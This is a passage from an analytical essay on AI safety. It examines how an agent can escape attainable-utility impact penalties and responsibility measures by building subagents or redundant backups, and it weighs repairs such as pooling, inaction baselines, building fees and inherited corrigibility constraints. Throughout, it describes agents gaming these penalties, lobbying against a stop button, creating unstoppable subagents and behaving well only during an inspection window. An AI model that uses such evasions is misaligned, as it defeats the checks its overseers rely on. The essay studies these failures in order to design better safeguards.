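Turner would have resisted the comparison from the start, since he called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement.

AUP works without assigning blame. In an illustrated account of the idea, Turner imagines an agent whose step north somehow causes a tornado in the east. He asks how the agent could work out which effects it is responsible for and answers "Forget about it," because the agent only has to compare its own attainable utilities.

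Turner had tried the other approach earlier, with a measure called whitelisting, and found a trade-off. Suppose an agent pushes a vase to one side and a person then decides to break it. If the agent is responsible for everything that would not have happened without it, it has a reason to restrain the person. Turner called such an agent clingy. If the measure excuses the agent for other people's choices, the agent can get them to cause harm on its behalf, for instance by threatening them. He guessed that a better formula, if one existed, might use some equivalent of the Shapley value.

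Turner's remark is sound as a point about building a penalty, since AUP dealt with vases and crates without any theory of blame. But the trade-off he had found earlier returns with subagents. AUP does not penalize an agent for what a subagent it builds could do, and the agent exploits this. A commenter proposed deleting the comparison with the no-op, but that would bring back clinginess by giving the agent a reason to interfere with people.

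The remark also holds in a sense Turner may not have intended. Replacing AUP with a responsibility measure would not have avoided the underlying weakness, because responsibility measures, including the Shapley value, rely on counterfactuals that an agent can arrange.

### How the failures differ

A shared weakness does not make the two failures equally bad. The AUP penalty can fall to exactly zero, and then no weight on it makes any difference. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces AUP's fixed weight with one that adjusts as the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This could help with a penalty that is too small, but multiplying zero by a larger weight still gives zero. A share of 1/(k+1) is always positive. With a heavier weight the agent needs more backups, and if they are expensive enough, gaming stops paying. (This is a property of Chockler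 and Halpern's degree, not of every responsibility measure. Marginal contribution drops to zero with a single backup.)

Another difference is that a builder must give up command of its subagent to escape a limit on gaining power, while an agent can game redundancy with backups it fully controls. Even if ten backups obeyed its every order, a model with variables only for the final acts would assign the agent a 1/11 share of responsibility. The order that activated the backups also counts as a cause if the model includes it, but someone has to add it, whereas AUP includes orders automatically.

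Adding the act of building to the calculation also affects the two cases differently. In the responsibility case it exposes the gaming, because a single decision to build all the backups has a degree of responsibility of 1 if only the backups do the harm. In the subagent case it changes nothing, because AUP already evaluates the act of building. The builder escapes the penalty because a well-designed subagent leaves the builder's attainable utilities unchanged at that moment. With inaction rollouts, building can incur a penalty for what the subagent does later, but this is because the calculation covers later steps, not because it includes a previously missing act.

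The measures also apply at different times. AUP measures an agent's abilities in advance, at every step, whether or not anything bad happens. An agent building a subagent therefore has to keep its attainable utilities constant throughout the construction, possibly for thirty auxiliary goals at once. A degree of responsibility concerns one outcome that has already occurred. To reduce it, an agent only needs its backups in place when the harm happens, and what it could have done before then does not matter.

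Judging afterwards lets an investigator find out who built what, but it still requires counterfactuals. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that when policies or environments involve chance, several causal models can fit everything that happened but differ on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They had to choose one class of models for their experiments, and they warn that such choices can significantly affect claims about causes.

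Unlike an impact penalty, a responsibility measure also requires someone to specify which outcome it applies to. An agent penalized only for its share of listed harms would face no penalty for breaking something that nobody had thought to list, whether or not there was a backup.

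## Whether one repair would fix both

A designer could try four changes to stop subagents from escaping an impact penalty and backups from diluting responsibility. The designer could treat a subagent's acts as its builder's own, compare the outcome with a world where the agent never acted, penalise the agent for building a subagent, or require every subagent to carry the same constraint.

### A vase and a backup

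Suppose a builder stands beside a vase that it can break in one step, and a badly written task gives it a one-time reward of 1 when the vase is gone. Its AUP penalty has two auxiliary goals, each worth 1: filling the vase with water, which takes one step, and getting any robot into a locked strongroom, which takes 12 steps by the builder's best route. The discount factor is 0.9, the penalty weight is 1.5, and the penalty uses the stepwise baseline without rollouts.

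If the builder breaks the vase alone, its Q-value for filling the vase is 0, compared with 0.81 for a no-op. The penalty is 1.5 × 0.81 = 1.22, which is more than the task is worth. A responsibility penalty with the same weight also deters the builder, because an agent that acts alone has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Now suppose the builder first spends one step making a subagent. The subagent stands down if the builder turns to either auxiliary goal, and otherwise hits the vase on the next step, at the same time as the builder. Making the subagent incurs no AUP penalty, because both auxiliary goals are as close as they would be after a no-op. Hitting the vase incurs none either, because the vase would now break even if the builder did nothing. The builder's degree of responsibility for the broken vase also falls to 1/2, since either blow was enough. With undiscounted penalties, the plans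 compare as follows:

| Plan | Reward | AUP penalty | Total under AUP | Responsibility penalty | Total under responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase alone | 0.90 | 1.22 | −0.32 | 1.50 | −0.60 |
| Build a backup, then both hit the vase | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The backup makes the harm worthwhile under both penalties. Afterwards, the subagent takes the strongroom key and waits one step from the door, ignoring all orders. Its value for entering is 0.9, but the builder's attainable utility for the strongroom stays at 0.9¹² = 0.282, so AUP does not measure the subagent's new power.

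### Treating the subagent's acts as the builder's

The most direct repair is to treat the builder and the subagent as one agent. A no-op then means that both do nothing, and attainable utility means the most they could achieve together.

This restores the AUP penalty for the vase, because the vase survives if neither of them acts. The builder's total falls to 0.81 − 1.22 = −0.41. The penalty also covers the key, because the pair's attainable utility for the strongroom rises from 0.282 to 0.9, as if the builder had taken the key. Pooling also stops redundancy gaming, provided the designer measures responsibility by agent. Both blows now belong to one agent, so its degree of responsibility is 2/2 = 1 and the plan is worth 0.81 − 1.5 = −0.69.

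One drawback is that the pair's ability grows as soon as the subagent exists, whatever its purpose. A coding agent that starts ten helpers to run tests could now do many other things sooner, and AUP would penalise it for that before the helpers had done anything. The designer also has to define a subagent, and Armstrong's comparison with a rolling boulder illustrates how difficult that is.

### A test for what a subagent is

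*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal test for agents, which it defines as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If an experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese and lets the mouse learn about the change, the mouse starts choosing left.

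In the test, the experimenter changes how one part of the system works and checks whether another part changes its rule for choosing in response. The experimenter then cuts the choice off from its effects. If the response disappears, the system was choosing for the sake of those effects. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which belong to the same agent. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents choose optimally and can find out about each change.

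A thermostat by itself fails this test, because it would keep switching the heater as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. The same applies to a trained policy that no longer learns.

This helps with the vase example, although Kenton and colleagues do not discuss impact penalties. Suppose that hitting the vase no longer removed it. A hard-wired subagent would hit it anyway, but the builder would have programmed the subagent differently. The agent is therefore the builder and subagent together, and the subagent's blow counts as the builder's action. We can treat a boulder the same way, by asking whether the builder would have pushed it somewhere else.

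However, the test determines only whose act the blow was. Applying AUP also requires knowing what the subagent could do, but a hard-wired subagent, like the boulder, has no alternatives to evaluate. If its program makes it wait outside the strongroom forever, the designer still has to decide whether it "could" go in.

The procedure also merges agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a game in which a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, and it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They consider this an error that future work should correct. A designer would want the procedure to merge a builder with a subagent that has the same goal, but not a helpful robot with its owner, because the robot would then be penalized for whatever its owner did. A builder could also avoid being merged with its subagent by giving the subagent a slightly different goal.

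The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a decision, the procedure may label that decision's direct effects as decisions instead. A model that leaves out the builder's choice of program could therefore show the subagent's blow as the subagent's own decision. The same omission lets backups dilute responsibility.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this problem is unavoidable. They adopt an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and they argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer. For example, an observer can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick around the person alone or around both. Abel and colleagues leave open how to make these choices. Their argument does not rule out a usable penalty,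 because a designer could fix one set of choices, but a capable builder could then design something that falls just outside the definition.

Watching what a system does is not enough either. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that external constraints can keep a system from doing what it is capable of. The subagent outside the strongroom does nothing, which reveals little about what it could do.

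### Alice and Bob's son

Pooling can penalise too much. The commenter asks who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. If creators answer for everything their creations do, Alice and Bob are always responsible. That may be fair if Carl is three and they left him alone with the vase, but it is hardly fair if he is forty.

Under a pooled AUP penalty, Alice and Bob would also be penalized when Carl learned to drive, because the family could then do more. Parents who cared about the penalty would have a reason to keep Carl from learning things or leaving the house.

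Kenton and colleagues' test might help to separate Carl from the subagent. If vases were unbreakable, Alice and Bob would probably have raised Carl in much the same way, but the builder would have programmed its subagent differently. However, if the designer applies the test to each effect separately, it clears the builder of every side effect the builder was not aiming at, which are the effects impact penalties are meant to catch. If the designer instead pools two agents whenever one has shaped the other for any purpose, Alice and Bob are again responsible for everything, since parents raise children with aims in mind.

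In software, it may be easier to decide what to pool, because an operating system can record which process started which. A designer could pool all the processes that descend from the builder. This would cover a coding agent's helpers without making the agent answerable for its users. It would miss a subagent that the builder set up on somebody else's computer, or a person the builder persuaded to help.

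### Comparing with a world where the agent never acted

The designer could penalize the agent for the whole difference between the actual outcome and what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The designer would then not need to identify subagents or divide the penalty into shares.

In the example, the vase would have survived if the builder had never acted, because there would have been no subagent. If a broken vase counts as 1, the builder incurs the full penalty of 1.5, no matter how many backups it made. An AUP penalty with this inaction baseline also registers the broken vase, because the builder's attainable utility for filling it is 0 instead of 0.9.

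This repair does less to limit power. The builder is still 12 steps from the strongroom, so its attainable utility for getting in hasn't changed. A measure of the state of the world wouldn't change much either, because the subagent has only picked up a key. The builder has a reason not to let the subagent enter the strongroom, but no strong reason to stop it from gaining the ability to enter.

Removing shares also brings back the problem with Ana and Ben, who each slid a bolt that was enough to lock Carla out. Suppose two builders belonging to different companies independently hit the vase at the same moment. If either had not acted, the other would still have broken it, so neither incurs a penalty. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The repair therefore works for backups that the agent made, but does worse than a graded measure when the other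 cause is independent.

A more serious drawback is that a constraint on the agent's own acts becomes a goal about the world. Suppose the builder opens a door and lets in a visitor, who is about to knock over two vases by accident. If the builder had never acted, the visitor would have stayed outside and both vases would have survived. The builder therefore expects a penalty of 2 × 1.5 = 3. If tying up the visitor counts as 1, the penalty for that is only 1.5, so the builder does better by tying the visitor up.

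A constraint against harming people or breaking vases would forbid the builder from hitting a vase or tying up the visitor, but would give it no reason to control what the visitor does. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a duty to keep one's promises from a goal of having as few broken promises as possible. Only somebody with the goal should break one promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs.

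The inaction baseline does not give the agent a goal about everything in the world. If the visitor would have come in anyway, the baseline includes the broken vases, and the builder has no reason to interfere. But the consequences of an action spread over time. Carl would not exist without Alice and Bob, so this measure counts every vase he ever breaks against them, even in adulthood.

### Penalising the act of building

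Another option is to include the decision to build the subagent in the measure. This works well for responsibility. If the model lists building the subagent and the builder's blow as separate acts, each has a degree of 1/2. The two penalties add up to 1.5, and the plan is worth −0.69 again. An agent-level measure gives the same result without the drawbacks of a sum. Higher-order responsibility also traces a harm back to an earlier choice, because Jiang and Naumov assign it to an agent who could have avoided a responsibility gap.

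This repair does nothing for AUP, which already evaluates the act of building, because the two values it compares are both 0.81. The designer would have to add a penalty for making any subagent. In the example, a penalty above 0.81 would leave the agent worse off for building the backup.

A flat penalty for each subagent would also apply to harmless ones. The penalty for two helpers would outweigh the value of a coding agent's task worth 1, but would barely matter to a builder with a task worth 100. It would also favour one powerful subagent over ten limited ones. The designer could make the penalty depend on what the subagent will do, but that requires predicting its effects and comparing them with a world without it, which inaction rollouts and the inaction baseline already do.

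The fee also requires a definition of a subagent. Detecting when an agent starts a new process may be easier than deciding which later events belong to the agent. Detecting new processes would be enough for an agent confined to software, but not for one that can assemble robots or push boulders.

### Subagents that carry the same constraint

Under the last repair, the builder may make only subagents that have the same constraint as itself. Because AUP is indexical, the inherited penalty has to cover changes in the subagent's own abilities. Taking the key then raises the attainable utility that the penalty covers, so the subagent has a reason to leave the key alone. If the penalty covers changes in the builder's abilities instead, the subagent can still take the key without a penalty. Any subagent that the subagent makes must have the constraint too.

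The repair does not save the vase if the builder and subagent hit it at the same moment. When each expects the other to hit it, the vase will break even if one of them does nothing, so both have an AUP penalty of 0. If either expected to act alone, the penalty would deter it, but both get the reward if they coordinate.

Redundancy gaming also survives. The builder and subagent each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a penalty of 0.75, which is too low to deter either. With nine subagents, each of the ten agents has a penalty of 0.15. The penalties add up to 1.5 in both cases, but no agent considers the total. If each agent did, the designer would in effect have pooled them.

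Most work on inherited constraints concerns shutdown, not impact. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed five conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent should shut down when told to, should neither prevent the shutdown command nor cause it, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. It should also build only subagents and successors that obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered did not meet the condition on subagents and successors.

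### Stoppable and unstoppable assembly lines

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested several designs in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When people press a button, the reward for a petrol car changes to −2, but the agent can lobby them to delay pressing it.

Holtman removes the agent's incentive to lobby by compensating it, when someone presses the button, for the reward it loses by switching goals. As a result, the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button.

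Next, Holtman lets the agent build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars, run by a subagent. The agent can choose a subagent that stops when told to or one that never stops, at the same price. In the simulations, the designs behaved as follows:

| Design | Second assembly line | Does the agent lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full compensation | Either, because the agent is indifferent | No |
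| Full compensation and a guard on future prospects | Stoppable | No |
| 90% compensation | Stoppable | Yes, but less |

The agent without compensation avoids the unstoppable line because it expects to lose reward after the press. Full compensation removes both this reason and the incentive to lobby. The guard restores the reason to avoid the line by imposing a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the new goal could expect less than a minimum reward. An unstoppable line would push the expected reward below that minimum because, after the press, it would lose 20 per step by making ten petrol cars, while the main line would earn only 10 from electric cars.

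The guard works only for subagents whose output the new goal counts. If a subagent makes petrol engines rather than whole cars, none of the designs gives the agent a reason to make it stoppable. A designer could penalise the existence of unstoppable subagents, but Holtman notes that this requires defining "stopped", and what counts as a subagent created by the agent, with as few loopholes as possible. Holtman also imagines that the agent subsidises a hobby club where people build petrol engines for fun. After the stop button is pressed, the agent should probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether the agent should also disband the club or stop its members from starting another with their own money.

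To prove corrigibility, Holtman assumes that agents will usually want subagents they can stop, because their plans may change. This is plausible for an ordinary agent, but an AUP agent has a reason to build subagents that ignore its orders. Later the same year, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) still listed subagents without a stop button among the concerns in the literature.

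### Copies and altered successors

The philosopher Elliott Thornley is more hopeful about inheritance. He wants to train agents that are neutral about how long they keep running, so that they will not give anything up to postpone a shutdown. He accepts that it is hard to make agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down, but he thinks copying reduces the problem.

A copy of a neutral artificial agent is also neutral, because it has the same parameters. To make a capable successor that isn't neutral, the agent would have to change those parameters, probably by training. It would then have its own alignment problem, because it would need to make the successor act on the agent's preferences. Thornley also thinks that people could watch for attempts to make such a successor more easily than for every possible form of resistance to shutdown. A neutral agent would not give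 anything up to hide the attempt.

This argument suits language-model agents, whose subagents are often the same model with different instructions. It is weaker for an agent that is good at training models or can write a simple program for the job, such as the few lines of code needed for the subagent in the vase example. Copying also preserves a trait only if the trait is in the parameters, so a penalty that outside software calculates for one process does not automatically apply to a copy.

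Redundancy gaming gets worse when an agent can copy itself using very few resources, because it can then have as many backups as it likes, each with the same responsibility penalty and the same diluted share of responsibility.

### Inheritance in Nayebi's framework

Nayebi's framework, which uses a version of AUP, explicitly covers subagents. Its utility has five parts, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. For deference, the agent scores 1 if it proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without asking or shuts itself down.

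The low-impact part allows for an agent that can't observe the whole state of the world. It uses k auxiliary functions u, each of which scores a state between 0 and 1:

Penalty = (1/k) Σ |E[u after doing nothing] − E[u after the action]|.

E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs. In the 2026 workshop version, "doing nothing" means that the agent is inactive for one step while the rest of the world carries on. A backup defeats this penalty as it defeats ordinary AUP. If u is 1 when the vase is intact and 0 otherwise, both expected values are 0 when the subagent is about to hit the vase.

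In the extended version, Nayebi assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the baseline is the agent's current beliefs. Because the vase is intact before the blow, the builder incurs the full penalty. But the builder would also incur that penalty if Carl broke the vase, so it has a reason to restrain Carl.

In both versions, the agent can take an action called "spawn", which starts a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt. A corrigible agent's subagents must themselves be corrigible at every later step. If the builder and subagent both follow this rule, each must ask before hitting the vase, and the vase survives if a human refuses both requests. Deference therefore prevents the harm even where the low-impact part fails, however many backups there are. However, a human has to judge every action of every subagent.

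For Theorem 3, which covers agents that spawn others, Nayebi chooses to "define the spawn action to explicitly inherit the values" of the agent that uses it, rather than deriving this inheritance from the agent's incentives. None of the five parts directly scores a new subagent's values. The workshop version suggests an auxiliary function for whether the agent's own values have changed, but that function does not cover the subagent's. If the agent could spawn any program it liked, the main obstacle to a dangerous one would be the human approving the request, who would need to recognise the danger.

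Theorem 3 covers only the agent's own failures, which are acting without approval, lying and having an impact. It has no separate term for what a subagent does.

The theorem's conditions are also very restrictive. Three safety margins must each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights on the five parts, with the last weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. One of these margins is smaller than the weight on low impact, which is the smallest of the first four weights, so M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/9.

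An agent with such a low discount factor barely plans ahead, and has little reason to spend time building a subagent. The limit on failures also includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, this factor is about 1.1 billion, so the agent's errors would have to be minute for the theorem to guarantee anything. (Nayebi does not spell out these consequences, but they follow from the stated conditions.)

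Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the inherited values, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any program, the proof constructs an agent that misbehaves only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always identify unsafe agents would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

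So a designer cannot let a builder make arbitrary subagents and rely on a perfect inspection. The designer could still check particular subagents, or allow only exact copies and programs from an approved list. Nayebi shows that an inspection becomes feasible if it covers a limited number of steps. But a builder that knew the limit could make a subagent that behaved well until those steps were over, much as Armstrong's subagent restrains itself only at the start.

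### The repairs side by side

Pooling is the only repair that stops all three problems in the vase example, but it depends on a good definition of a subagent. Inheritance limits a subagent's power, and the inaction baseline registers harm from backups the agent made, so the two complement each other. A designer who combined them would still have to enforce inheritance and deal with the incentive to interfere with other people.

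| Repair | Does AUP register the broken vase? | Does AUP register the subagent's power? | Does it stop redundancy gaming? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the subagent's acts as the builder's | Yes | Yes, if the designer can say what the subagent could do | Yes, if the measure counts by agent | Needs a definition of a subagent, and may penalise the builder for too much |
| Compare with a world where the agent never acted | Yes | No | Yes for backups the agent made, no for independent ones | Gives the agent a reason to interfere with others |
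| Penalise the act of building | No, though a large enough fee deters the builder | No, though a large enough fee deters the builder | Yes, if the model treats the building as one act or the measure counts by agent | A fee penalises harmless subagents too |
| Require subagents to carry the same constraint | No, if both act at once | Yes, if the constraint refers to the subagent's own abilities | No | Somebody has to enforce the inheritance |
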